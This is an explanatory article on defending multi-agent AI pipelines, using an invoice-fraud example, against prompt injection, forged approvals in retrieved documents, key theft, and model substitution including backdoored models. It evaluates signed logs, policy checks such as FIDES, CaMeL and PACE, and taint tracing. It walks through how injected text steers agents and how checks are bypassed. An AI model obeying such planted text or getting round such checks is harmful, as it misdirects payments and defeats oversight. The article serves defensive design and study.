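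3. Record 3 still has the digest 90c4, which matches the value in record 4.

The error appears at record 3 although the change is in record 2. Quadri describes the same effect in a loan application, where altering the entry for a sanctions check makes verification fail at the next entry. The mismatch alone doesn't show whether someone changed record 2 or the digest stored in record 3. If the agents' software signed both records, the altered one is the one with the invalid signature.

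The end of the chain is weaker because nothing refers to record 4. Deleting it leaves a valid chain of three records and no sign of a payment. Liu and Yu put a signed count of the earlier records into each record, so a verifier notices if someone cuts off the beginning. The count doesn't reveal that record 4 is missing, because the count in record 3 is still correct. To detect the deletion, the company has to keep the latest digest somewhere else.

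### When the keeper rewrites the whole chain

An employee who controls the log can avoid the failed comparison. After changing record 2, the employee puts its new digest into record 3, and record 3's new digest into record 4. All three comparisons then succeed. According to Liu and Yu, hashes without signatures fail against every kind of tampering in their study, because anyone can compute a hash.

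If the records are signed, the employee also needs the keys for records 2, 3 and 4. These may be easy to get if one administrator account at the company gives access to all of them. Quadri's software uses a single secret key for each chain, so anyone who can check a chain can also forge it. The operator has this key and can therefore rewrite the records, although Quadri writes that neither the operator nor a compromised database account can do so. The claim does hold for a database account without the key. Elsewhere, Quadri leaves protection against forgery by a single party to future work.

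The usual remedy is to give a digest of the log to someone outside the company. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, suggests doing this at regular intervals, such as hourly or daily, using a timestamp service, a public log or a blockchain. The outsider receives only a few bytes and learns nothing about the suppliers.

The interval between timestamps is the time an insider has to change a record unnoticed. If the company sends its latest digest for timestamping at midnight, an employee who rewrites the case at 11 p.m. gets a valid timestamp for the false version, while one who rewrites it the next morning ends up with a chain that doesn't match the stored digest. Timestamps also limit the damage from a stolen key, because the thief can backdate a forged record but can't get a timestamp from last month for it.

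Even with timestamps, the keeper of a log can maintain two versions and show one to the auditor and the other to the bank. Witnesses can detect this by comparing what they have received. Zhou mentions using independent monitors for this, and also a log in which several operators must approve each new record. Zhou's prototype uses a log run by the company and relies on the company not to omit or reorder records. Independent monitors and shared approval cause delays or extra work, and for a log of supplier payments, a daily digest stored with the company's outside auditor may be enough.

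### Merkle trees

To check a hash chain, a verifier needs every record in it. This is inconvenient if the bank wants to see one approval and the log also contains other suppliers' data. A Merkle tree solves the problem by hashing records in pairs. Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems*, use one for agents' actions, modelled on the public logs that record website certificates. For four records, the calculation is:

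*L*ᵢ = H(0x00 ‖ *R*ᵢ) for each record,

*N*₁₂ = H(0x01 ‖ *L*₁ ‖ *L*₂) and *N*₃₄ = H(0x01 ‖ *L*₃ ‖ *L*₄),

root = H(0x01 ‖ *N*₁₂ ‖ *N*₃₄).

The symbol ‖ means joining the data end to end. The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish records from pairs of digests, so nobody can pass off a pair as a record. The log's operator signs the root together with the number of records and the time.

To prove that record 2 is in the log, the company sends the bank that record, *L*₁ and *N*₃₄. The bank computes *L*₂, then *N*₁₂ and the root, and compares the result with the signed root. It never sees the other three records. This is called an inclusion proof, and it stays short as the log grows. The company's 2,000 cases produce 8,000 records a month, and proving that one record is in a log of that size takes 13 digests. A consistency proof uses a similar set of digests to show that a later version of the log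 contains the earlier version unchanged, with new records only at the end.

Kamimura says the two kinds of proof together can reveal omitted records, but this is true only of records removed after they enter the log. If the payer's software never recorded the payment, both proofs would still succeed, and the sequence numbers would show no gap unless the software had assigned one before the payment. Comparing the log with the bank's statement would reveal the omission.

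### Three ways to link records between organisations

So far one company has run all four agents. Suppose it now hires an outside payment firm to run the payer. After a theft, the two may disagree about whether the company ordered the payment. Liu and Yu compare three designs for this situation, in which one organisation (the "parent", here the company) hands work to another (the "child", here the payment firm) and each has its own signing key.

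A signed linked list is the four-record chain with signatures added. The payment firm's software computes the digest of the company's approval record, puts it in the payment record and signs that record with the firm's key.

In the Merkle variant, the software computes a root over all the records in the case so far, puts it in the payment record and signs it. The root would allow short proofs about single records, but a verifier who wants the complete path must still check every record. As in the linked list, only the payment firm signs the new link.

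In the co-signed graph, both organisations sign the link. The software first prepares the payment record *v*ᴮ with the list of signatures left empty. It then combines this with the digest of the company's approval record *v*ᴬ and a label for the purpose of the signature:

τ = (label, H(*v*ᴬ), *v*ᴮ without signatures).

The company and the payment firm each sign τ, and then the firm signs the completed record. Because τ contains the payment record's nonce and the digest of its output, a signature for one payment isn't valid for another.

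Suppose a thief steals the payment firm's key and wants a transfer to look like an order from the company. The thief takes a genuine approval record from an earlier case and writes a payment record that names that approval as its parent. The thief then computes the approval's digest for the linked list, or a new root for the Merkle variant, and signs. Every cryptographic check succeeds in both designs because none of them requires anything from the company. An investigator who read the approval might notice that it concerned another supplier, but the software would accept the link.

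In the co-signed graph, the thief also needs the company's signature on τ, which can't be produced with the payment firm's key. Liu and Yu prove that an attacker who holds only the child's key has a negligible chance of success, assuming nobody can forge signatures or find two inputs with the same digest. The same attacker always succeeds against the linked list and the Merkle variant. However, the extra signature doesn't protect against every key theft.

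| Stolen key | What the thief tries | Linked list and Merkle variant | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment firm's | Claim that the company ordered a payment | Accept | Rejects |
| Company's | Change the approval after a payment record refers to it | Reject | Rejects |
| Either organisation's | Rewrite its own records from some point to the end | Accept | Accepts |
| Both | Invent an order and a matching payment | Accept | Accepts |

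Co-signing is also only useful if the company's software compares each request from the payment firm with the work the company handed over. If the software signs every request, the thief can get a signature just by asking for one. Even with this check, the signature only confirms that the records are linked and doesn't authorize payment. The handoff fails if the company's signing service refuses or doesn't answer in time, so the service has to be online.

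Liu and Yu recommend using the linked list within one organisation and co-signing between organisations that need proof of each other's consent. The original supplier company runs all four agents itself, so a second signature from the same key store would add little.

### Tests, costs and trust assumptions

Liu and Yu altered records in five ways. They inserted a record without a real parent, removed one from the middle of a chain, moved one to another chain, changed an earlier record after others referred to it, and gave a record more children than the rules allowed. They tried each method 1,000 times on each design, then repeated the first four with additional checks of signatures, expiry dates and outputs. The software accepted none of the 27,000 altered records.

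The number is less impressive than it sounds because any correct program with secure keys must reject all these alterations. The test checks for programming errors in a fixed list of cases and doesn't estimate how often real attackers would succeed. In a separate test, where the child's key was stolen, the linked list accepted the false claim.

| | No records | Linked list | Merkle variant | Co-signed graph |
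|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to check the links | – | 24.3 µs | 72.7 µs | 499.2 µs |
| Average time for a complete task | 770.8 ms | 826.2 ms | – | 813.1 ms |
| Size of the records for a task | 0 bytes | 1,868 bytes | – | 2,096 bytes |

The abstract describes the times in the first row as per hop, while the evaluation describes them as averages for a five-level path. Either way, checking five links takes less than 3 milliseconds. For the complete tasks, the researchers ran a parent agent, a child agent and a tool as separate programs on one laptop, with a small local language model. They repeated the task 30 times for each design.

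The co-signed graph was 42.3 milliseconds (5.5%) slower than the version without records. Signing can't explain all of this difference, because the linked list needs fewer signatures and took even longer. The direct measurements are more reliable, with 11.6 milliseconds for issuing the child's record and 16.7 for full verification, compared with 681.3 for the language model's answer. In a second test on three Amazon servers, issuing took 3.7 milliseconds and verification 5.0, excluding encrypted connections and a dedicated key-management service.

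At this rate, 2,000 cases with one such handoff each would produce about 4 megabytes of records a month. Zhou's software verified 100,000 records, enough to cover about a year of the supplier company's cases, in 3.46 seconds. The computing required is therefore a weak argument against signing, and managing the keys is probably harder.

The guarantees rest on three assumptions. The software around each agent must sign what the agent actually released. If an intruder controls that software, it will produce valid signatures for false records. Someone must also control who can join the registry that links keys to organisations. In an open registry, a thief could enrol an invented payment firm and sign everything correctly. The two organisations must not collude or have both their keys stolen. If they keep their keys with the same cloud provider under one badly protected account, a single break-in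 could expose both.

Liu and Yu's prototype also lacks features a company would need. It has no complete procedure for replacing old keys. A list of used nonces protects only the verifier that keeps the list, so a thief could show an old record to a different verifier.

### Why a signature does not show which model ran

The model version field contains whatever the signing software was told to write. Suppose the payment firm promises to use an expensive model but runs a cheaper one. It can write the expensive model's name into the record and sign it. The signature is valid, the output has the right digest, and every comparison in the chain passes. As Zhou puts it, signing proves attribution but not that the declared computation took place.

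The problem spreads along a chain of agents. Zhou assigns each agent a reproducibility level, which is "full" if running the model again gives the same output, "statistical" if the new output is similar enough, and "none" if the agent promises neither. For a chain *v*₀ → *v*₁ → … → *v*ₙ that starts with a person or an organisation *v*₀, the chain verifiability depth is

CVD(*v*ₙ) = min { *j* ≥ 1 : *v*ⱼ is an agent with level "none" },

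and it equals *n* if there is no such agent. Zhou's chain verifiability theorem then states that if CVD(*v*ₙ) = *k* < *n*, nobody can verify that the output of any agent after *v*ₖ comes from a legitimate computation starting at *v*₀. This holds even if the later agents are fully reproducible.

In the supplier chain, let *v*₀ be the company and let *v*₁ to *v*₄ be the reader, summariser, reviewer and payer. If only the summariser has level "none", the depth is 2. An investigator can re-run the reviewer and confirm that it processed the case note correctly, but can't establish that the declared summariser model wrote the note. The approval may therefore be a correct response to a text from some other model. The same applies to the payer.

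The definition has a small flaw, since a depth of 4 can mean either that every agent is reproducible or that only the payer isn't, so a report should state which. The theorem also covers only how the text was produced, not whether it is correct. An employee can check the account number in the note against the notice without knowing which model wrote the note. Conversely, all four agents could be reproducible and still pay the thief. If an unverifiable agent must be in the middle of a chain, Zhou recommends a checkpoint, such as human review or a second run, before the next agent continues.

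Missing records have a similar effect. To re-run the reviewer, the investigator needs its exact input, confirmed by the summariser's signature, and cannot continue the check if that record is missing.

### Checking the model, and what it costs

| Method | What it can show | Cost according to Zhou | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model again | The output resembles what the declared model produces | One more model call per check | The checker needs the same model version and the original text |
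| Prove the similarity without revealing the texts | Two hidden texts are similar enough | 0.17 to 0.75 seconds per proof | Doesn't show that the model wrote either text |
| Prove the whole computation | The declared model produced this output | About 120 seconds per proof for a model with 7 billion parameters | Slow even for a small model |
| Trusted hardware | The declared program ran on a protected chip | Special processors | Most hosted model services don't offer it |

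Re-running is the most practical method at present, but many models don't give the same answer twice. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers with 5,400 calls, using the setting that should make their answers least random. On average, two answers from the same model had the same character at 53.8% of positions, compared with 11.4% for answers from different models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 98.7%, while Kimi K2.5 scored only 16.9%. One extra word near the start shifts every later character, so a harmless change can produce a very low score. Most of the models tested are now more than a year old, and a company would have to test its own models.

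For a highly repeatable model, a mismatch in one disputed case is fairly strong evidence that a different model ran. For a model like Kimi K2.5, it means little. The company can instead test the agent regularly with many prompts. If it passes all of *n* randomly chosen checks, then with 99% confidence it would fail on at most

ε = 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*)

of similar prompts. This gives about 9% for 50 checks and 2.3% for 200. A limit of 2.3% would still allow a suspicious answer in 46 of 2,000 cases a month, and the company has only 4 forgeries. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real cases and that the payment firm doesn't recognise them. A firm that knew when a test was coming could simply use the right model that day.

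Zhou also retrained three small open models to contain hidden triggers and tried to detect when they were substituted for the originals. With ten prompts, the checks succeeded 99.1% of the time on average. This was an easy test, because the altered models' ordinary answers differed from the originals' at least as much as a different model's would. An attacker who changed the model less would be harder to detect.

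Cryptographic proofs avoid some of these problems. A proof of similarity protects confidential text, but the verifier has to trust whoever reran the model. A proof of the whole computation doesn't require a second run. Zhou's figure of 120 seconds per output comes from another system, BAID. At that speed, proving all four agents' outputs for 2,000 cases a month would take about 11 days of computing, and a large commercial model would presumably take much longer. Zhou considers the delay acceptable for some financial settlements.

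Trusted hardware runs a program in a protected part of a processor and issues a signed statement identifying the program. The company then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the payment firm's word. Zhou regards this as the strongest option where it is available. The other records are still needed, because a protected agent could acquire new tools or lack a log of its exchanges.

The forged notice works even when partners run the models they declared, so it makes sense for the supplier company to re-run only a sample of cases and reserve the expensive proofs for partners with a reason to substitute a cheaper model.

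### Draft standards

Two companies can check each other's records only if their software uses the same format. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, hosts several proposals for such a format. All of them are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless renewed. Publication as a draft doesn't mean the IETF has adopted the proposal.

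Kamimura's VAP draft dates from July 2026 and expires on 22 January 2027. It describes how existing IETF work could fit together, using one set of specifications for append-only logs, another for evidence about the machine that produced a record, and a third for signatures. It defines no file format or protocol. Kamimura presents it as a way to find out whether the IETF should coordinate such work.

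Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture is more specific to agents because it connects the user's request with delegations, changes in authorisation and the final action. It is also an individual proposal, outside the IETF's formal publication process. They updated the draft on 7 September 2026, and it expires on 11 March 2027.

Other proposals focus on the records themselves. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a JSON format with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the type of action, the outcome and the level of trust. That version was due to expire on 29 September 2026. The IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft on records of agents' conversations, was due to expire on 29 August 2026. A company that builds a log now should therefore keep the format easy to change. It can start with digests, times, parent records and signatures, which appear in most of the proposals.

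### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Kamimura summarises Article 12 as requiring automatic records of events throughout a system's lifetime, detailed enough to identify risks and monitor its operation. Kamimura also lists keeping logs for at least six months, recording human intervention, and using storage that reveals tampering. The last item is an interpretation, so a company should check the Act's text before treating hash chains or signatures as legally required.

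An amendment known as the AI Omnibus has postponed these duties, which Kamimura's draft still lists as enforceable from 2 August 2026. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to the law firm White & Case's alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education or credit assessment. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices or machinery, the trade association Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028.

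An agent pipeline that only pays supplier invoices probably isn't a high-risk system, because routine payments don't resemble the uses on that list. A company that used the same agents to decide on customers' credit would have to examine the duties much more closely.

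## Checking the record before an agent acts

A signed log helps an investigator after a theft. To prevent a theft, software has to check the record before the payer sends money and refuse any payment the record doesn't support.

### The confused deputy

In the supplier example, the payer can send money from the company's account, but the thief and the reader, which only searches files and mail, can't. When the forged notice reaches the payer through the case note, the payer uses its legitimate authority for the thief's purpose. Hardy described this pattern in 1988 as the confused deputy problem, in which a component with little authority leads one with more authority to misuse that authority.

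Restricting access rights isn't enough, because the payer needs the right to pay suppliers to do its job. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* advises developers to assume that anything an agent can do at a user's request can also happen through a model's mistake or an injected prompt. Telling the payer to be more suspicious leaves the decision with a model that reads the attacker's text. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* argues that an attacker who can mislead that model can also get around a check that relies on it. A policy check avoids this problem because it runs outside the model.

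### An experiment with a compromised reviewer

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests such a check on four agents. A supervisor passes each task to a researcher, a validator reviews the result, and an executor carries out the action on a database of email records. The validator corresponds to the supplier company's reviewer and the executor to its payer. The researcher and the validator ran on the same model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters. The team wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran them all with three random seeds.

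The executor made two checks before acting. It required a signed token valid for one task and one use, and it checked a separate policy to see whether the action was allowed to access the data. In the first attack, a malicious routine replaced the validator and forged its approvals. All 72 unsafe trials ended in execution without the two checks and none did with them, even though the attacker still controlled the validator every time.

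The researchers then switched the checks on one at a time, against an attacker who also held the signing key. They ran this part with one seed, so each row covers 60 trials, 24 of them unsafe.

| Checks before execution | Unsafe tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 24 of 24 |
| Signed token only | 24 of 24 |
| Policy only | 0 of 24 |
| Both | 0 of 24 |

The signature didn't stop any attacks because the attacker could produce a valid one. As Safin and colleagues put it, "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". Signed tokens may still help against an attacker without the key, who can't forge an approval or reuse an old one, but the experiment didn't test this.

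Several of these results follow from how the tests were designed. The malicious routine never called the language model, so it bypassed the review in every trial, and without checks nothing else could block an action it approved. The policy in the main test also copied the labels that the researchers used to score the tasks. Its perfect result therefore shows that the software enforced the policy, not that the policy could recognise an unsafe action. Safin and colleagues repeated the test with a handwritten list of permitted actions that did not use the labels, to address this problem. The list also stopped every unsafe action, but the same group wrote both the list and the tasks.

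Designers can still learn from the ablation. If one administrator account gives access to all the signing keys, as it might at the supplier company, the policy has to be stored where that account can't change it.

### A forged approval in a document

The second attack left the validator in place. The researcher retrieved a document containing a false statement that someone had already approved the task, with an invented confidence score and origin. This time a language model made the decision, so the results weren't fixed in advance.

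The validator never approved an unsafe task, even with the executor's checks switched off. But the forged approval also led it to block legitimate tasks, 49.1% of them (53 of 108) with the checks on and 59.3% with them off. The checks only run after the validator approves a task, so the difference came from variation in the validator's answers between runs.

This helps an attacker who wants to disrupt the company, though not one who wants money. The attacker could hold up half the month's payments by sending emails claiming that the finance director had already approved each invoice.

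Safin and colleagues added a filter between the researcher and the validator. The filter was another call to the same model, with instructions to remove any claim that another agent had approved the task or that nobody needed to review it. The share of legitimate tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. The validator wrongly approved 3 of 72 unsafe trials (4.2%), up from none without the filter, but the executor's checks stopped all three.

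According to the researchers, the validator had been rejecting tasks out of general suspicion and made a few mistakes once it had to judge each one. The forged claim may also have been useful evidence that the filter removed. A company that uses such a filter should keep the original text in the record and run the policy check on the record instead of the cleaned version.

The forged approvals were conspicuous, which made them easy to filter out. In a separate test, the filter correctly classified all 60 clean documents and all 60 forged ones. A subtler false claim would probably get past the filter more often, but it would not get past the policy check, which does not use the documents' contents.

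However, a list of permitted actions isn't enough for the supplier company, because a rule like "The payer may pay suppliers" would allow the payment to the thief. The rule must also depend on where the account number came from.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes FIDES, a design by Microsoft researchers. FIDES applies the lowest-trust rule and also labels each piece of data with who may read it.

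To stop one outside email from making every later step untrusted, FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the main model's input. Suppose a user asks for a summary of three emails, to go to a colleague:

1. The main model calls the mail tool. The software stores the emails in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable. The summary goes into another variable.
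3. The main model calls the message tool with the colleague's name, which came from the user, and the name of the second variable.

A command hidden in an email can spoil the summary, but it can't choose the recipient or call another tool.

Before an action with real effects, the software can apply two rules. For a call *f* with arguments *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the first requires

min(*t*(*f*), *t*(*a*₁), …, *t*(*a*ₙ)) = trusted,

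where *t*(*f*) is the trust level of the text that led the model to choose the call. The second rule concerns secrets. If *R* is the set of people who can read a channel and *S* the set who may read the data, the software sends the data only if *R* ⊆ *S*. A developer can loosen the first rule for some arguments, for example by demanding a trusted recipient but accepting an untrusted message text.

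Sometimes the main model's next step depends on what an email says. It can then query the second model for a yes or no, which leaves an attacker very little room for a hidden command. In the supplier case, the query could be "Does this mail announce a new account?" The researchers left this feature out of their tests.

The researchers evaluated FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attacks that plant instructions in the data. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attack attempts succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its rules, and none against FIDES with them. The benchmark's scoring counted three successes against FIDES with its rules, but the researchers reclassified them as failures after reading the runs.

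| Tasks completed without an attack | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same rules. It completed about 50%, compared with about 84% for an agent without rules. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES led the ordinary agent under the same rules by 16 points. Both models are now old, and newer ones may handle the variables better.

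Better models won't remove all of the loss. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment. FIDES blocks these tasks by design because the file is untrusted. Paying a supplier from an invoice is one such task.

The zero also means less than it seems to. The researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so no attack could come from a mislabelled field. The tested rules checked what had led the model to choose a tool, but not the tool's arguments. A payment the user had requested could therefore have carried the false account number in a variable. To stop it, the company would have to apply the stricter rule to the account number, and FIDES would then also refuse a genuine new number.

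A trusted context doesn't guarantee a sensible decision either. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a transaction by its amount alone, without opening the untrusted description, and changed the password. The rules allowed this because nothing untrusted had entered the context.

### CaMeL and rules for a whole run

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, also uses a second model without tools, but sets the plan earlier. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's main model reads only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that takes the call, its arguments and their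 labels and returns "allow" or "deny".

A plan might read a channel's messages, have the second model find Bob's address in them, and send Bob a message. A command hidden in the messages can't add a step to this plan, but a false message can supply the wrong address, so the policy has to block any address that came from the channel.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. A sandbox that allows outgoing mail also allows a plausible email that leaks secrets, whereas CaMeL can check each message based on where its contents came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because the language's flexible features make it hard to prove where information can flow.

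CaMeL's policies cannot easily express rules about a whole run, because each policy is a function that checks one call at a time. For example, the supplier company might require that every payment on hold eventually goes out or gets cancelled. CaMeL also detects a missing approval only when it reaches the step that needs it, after spending time and money on all the earlier steps.

Nikolaou and colleagues therefore add a check of the plan before it runs. Their software turns the program into a diagram of all the states it can reach and tests rules such as

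AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "in every state on every possible path". The rule rejects any plan that could send a payment whose recipient or amount came from untrusted data. The software reports the path that breaks the rule, and the main model can repair the plan, for example by adding an approval step. To keep the diagram finite, the software treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It also can't check anything that depends on actual values, such as whether an account number matches the one on file, so CaMeL still has to do that during the run.

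*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. Newer tests by the developers of a competing design are less favourable to CaMeL.

### PACE

That design is PACE, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, built for agents whose planning already depends on outside text, such as tool descriptions and downloaded skills. They argue that a company can't settle the matter by inspecting a skill in advance. A mail skill may always run the same code while its written instructions tell the model what to put in the message. Harmless instructions might specify a fixed template, and malicious ones a copy of a password. A reviewer who looks only at the code can't tell the two apart, so PACE checks each call just before it runs:

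1. The software freezes the proposed call and compares its arguments with values it has already recorded. A match links an argument to its source.
2. It looks for a path from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect. If it finds one, it looks for the cheapest way to cut the path, which usually means blocking the call.
3. It lists the effects the call would have and compares them with a permission derived only from the user's authenticated request. The permission limits the purpose, the target, the arguments, the budget and the time.

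Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three recent models. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. The table gives their AgentDojo results, listing the success rate of the most effective group of attacks and then the share of tasks completed.

| | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.0% / 62.6% | 99.8% / 75.7% | 100.0% / 73.8% |
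| CaMeL | 0.3% / 35.1% | 28.1% / 60.0% | 36.1% / 57.0% |
| PACE | 0.0% / 59.7% | 5.1% / 75.3% | 8.1% / 72.1% |

Such comparisons depend heavily on how well the testers adapt other people's software and write policies for it. On WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, PACE's developers report attack success rates of 24% to 40% for FIDES, compared with 5% to 19% for an agent with no defence. A system that only adds restrictions should hardly make attacks easier, so they may have adapted FIDES poorly. The figures for PACE are also the developers' own, and its worst result was a 30.8% attack success rate on one set of injected instructions.

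Li and colleagues also used a program to search for new attacks on 30 targets outside the user's permission. It succeeded on 21 targets without a defence and on none with PACE, a result compatible with a true success rate with PACE of up to 11.4%.

Another experiment, on 1,167 cases with the Qwen model, tested the two checks separately. On its AgentDojo cases, either check alone reduced attack success from 37.4% to zero. Cutting paths alone reduced task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%, while checking effects alone reduced it to 64.6%. With the complete system, it was 67.2%. Comparing an action with what the user asked for therefore seems to disrupt far fewer tasks than blocking whatever untrusted data might have influenced. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, the complete system reduced task completion in this sample from 66.7% to 33.3%. This is hard to reconcile with the main finding that PACE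 lowers task completion by at most three percentage points on the full benchmarks, although the sample had a different mix of tasks.

The tested version of PACE could release a call that the second step had blocked if the third step approved it. The formal guarantee that no recorded path remains open applies only to a stricter version, which Li and colleagues didn't evaluate. PACE can also miss a path if a model has paraphrased, translated or split up the data, or if a tool has effects missing from its description.

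The difficulty for the supplier company is that the request, "Pay this month's invoices," contains no account numbers. If the permission covers any account that appears in an invoice, it covers the thief's account too. If it covers only accounts in the payment file, the company needs another rule for suppliers who change banks.

### What a policy check costs

The check takes negligible computing time. In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) measured a policy check that also writes a record of each decision. Half the decisions took no more than 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took no more than 9.61. Fatmi's company develops the software and ran the test on a single workstation. A busy network would add delays. Even if every check took a hundred times the higher figure, checking 2,000 payments a month would take just over half an hour.

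The bigger drawbacks of these checks are the work they refuse and the human time they take. FIDES's banking results show how much ordinary business a strict rule can block. A company can have an employee review refused tool calls, but only as many as the employee can check properly.

A rule about payments to new accounts doesn't need to anticipate the wording of the notice, the forged letterhead or the number of agents that repeat the claim. The common objection that a policy only covers cases its author foresaw is a serious one for rules that describe attacks, because thieves think of new methods and no company can write a rule for each.

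Few actions need a strict rule. In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that handles software bug reports with four tools. The agent can read reports and files freely. The tool that writes files won't run once untrusted text is in the conversation, and the tool that posts public comments won't run if private data is there. A blocked action can appear as a request for human approval. Fatmi's software by default blocks any action its policy doesn't cover, so a gap in the policy causes a delay rather than a theft.

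This reply is good but incomplete, because someone still has to identify the dangerous actions and label the data. Microsoft's toolkit treats a data source as trusted if the developer forgot to label it. A thief can sometimes also get the same result through a less obvious action. If an agent can update the payment file, the thief can get around the rule about new accounts by having the agent write the false number into the file, so that the payment goes to an account "on file". The thief can have the supplier's telephone number changed in the same way. The company therefore needs strict rules for at least three actions: paying an account that isn't on file, changing an account on file, and changing a contact on file.

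### Stopping the supplier payment

Suppose the new account number is in the small print of an ordinary invoice, and the check on arrival misses it. The reader, summariser and reviewer agents each pass the number on, and their software signs the records. The payer agent then proposes a transfer.

The policy check finds that all four signatures are valid, the digests match and the reviewer's approval is genuine. A policy that required only this would allow the payment.

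The company's rule asks for more. Let *a* be the account in the proposed payment and *F* the account on file. The software permits the payment only if

*a* = *F*, or a confirmation *K* exists with account(*K*) = *a* and contact(*K*) on file before the invoice arrived.

Here *a* differs from *F*, and there is no confirmation because the claim's status is still "unchecked". The software refuses the payment and puts the case on an employee's list. The employee calls the supplier on the old number, learns that the account hasn't changed, and records the claim as false. If the invoice itself is genuine, the payer can then pay it to the account on file.

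If the supplier really has changed banks, the employee creates the confirmation and the software releases the payment. The confirmation should cover only this account. Fatmi's software similarly issues a signed permit for every action, containing a digest of the exact call. If the payer changed the account or the amount after the permit was issued, the digest would no longer match and the bank connection would reject the transfer. If the check on arrival has already led to a telephone call, the payment check can reuse the confirmation from that call.

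The rule can work even if none of the four models notices anything odd, but only if the old telephone number still reaches the supplier and the employee actually calls it. If the employee instead replies to the address on the invoice, gets an answer from the thief and enters the old number in the record, the resulting confirmation would pass every test.

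## Tracing a bad decision back to its source

Suppose the employee did reply to the address on the invoice, the thief confirmed the new account, and the payment went out. Three weeks later, the real supplier asks for its money. An investigator now has to work backwards from the transfer.

The signed records make the first steps easy. The transfer's record identifies the confirmation that released it, and the confirmation identifies the employee and the contact used. The payer's record also leads back through the approval and the case note to the reader's report. The reader had opened twelve files about this supplier, but the records don't show which of them led to the payment.

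### Three kinds of influence

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways outside data can influence an action. In the simplest, the content reappears in the action, as the false account number does in the transfer. A model may also reword or translate the content before it reaches the action.

Content can also change which action the agent chooses without appearing in that action. A forged email threatening to stop deliveries tomorrow might make the payer send an instant transfer instead of waiting for the weekly batch. Nothing in the transfer comes from the email, so a text search would find no connection.

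Finally, an agent can store content and use it later. The payer's note "The supplier's account has changed" could redirect a payment two months later, in a session whose log doesn't contain the notice. The stored content may reappear in the action or only affect the choice, so an investigator has to trace it through memory first and then check which of these effects it had.

### How NeuroTaint works backwards

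Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, a program that examines an agent's log after the run but doesn't block anything. A policy file lists which tools are sources and which are sinks, and the program looks for a path from a source to a sink.

NeuroTaint first builds a provenance graph. Each tool call becomes a node, and the links between nodes carry labels that identify the original source. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels with it, and when the agent retrieves it in a later session, the program restores them. A restored label alone doesn't count as a finding, so when the agent calls a sink, such as a payment tool, the program compares the call with every source that has a path to it.

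The comparison has four stages, from the cheapest to the most general:

1. NeuroTaint adds a unique random marker to each source when the agent reads it. If the marker turns up in the action, the agent copied from that source.
2. It calculates how much text the source and the action share in the same order, |LCS| / min(source length, action length), where LCS is their longest common subsequence. A value of 0.15 or more normally counts as a match.
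3. A small language model converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A similarity of at least 0.60 counts as a match, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
4. The program repeats the comparison of meaning with short pieces of the source, because one planted sentence hardly affects the meaning of a long web page.

In the supplier case, the second stage would probably be enough because the transfer contains the whole account number. The first stage can be used only if the marker was in place before the theft.

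If all four stages find nothing, NeuroTaint runs a counterfactual test. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found," and leaves the rest of the history unchanged. A language model then judges whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the call.

In the example of the threatening mail, the judge would read the payer's history without the mail and decide whether an instant transfer was still likely. The payer doesn't run again, so the result is one model's prediction about another, and the confidence score is the judge's own estimate.

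### Results on 400 scenarios

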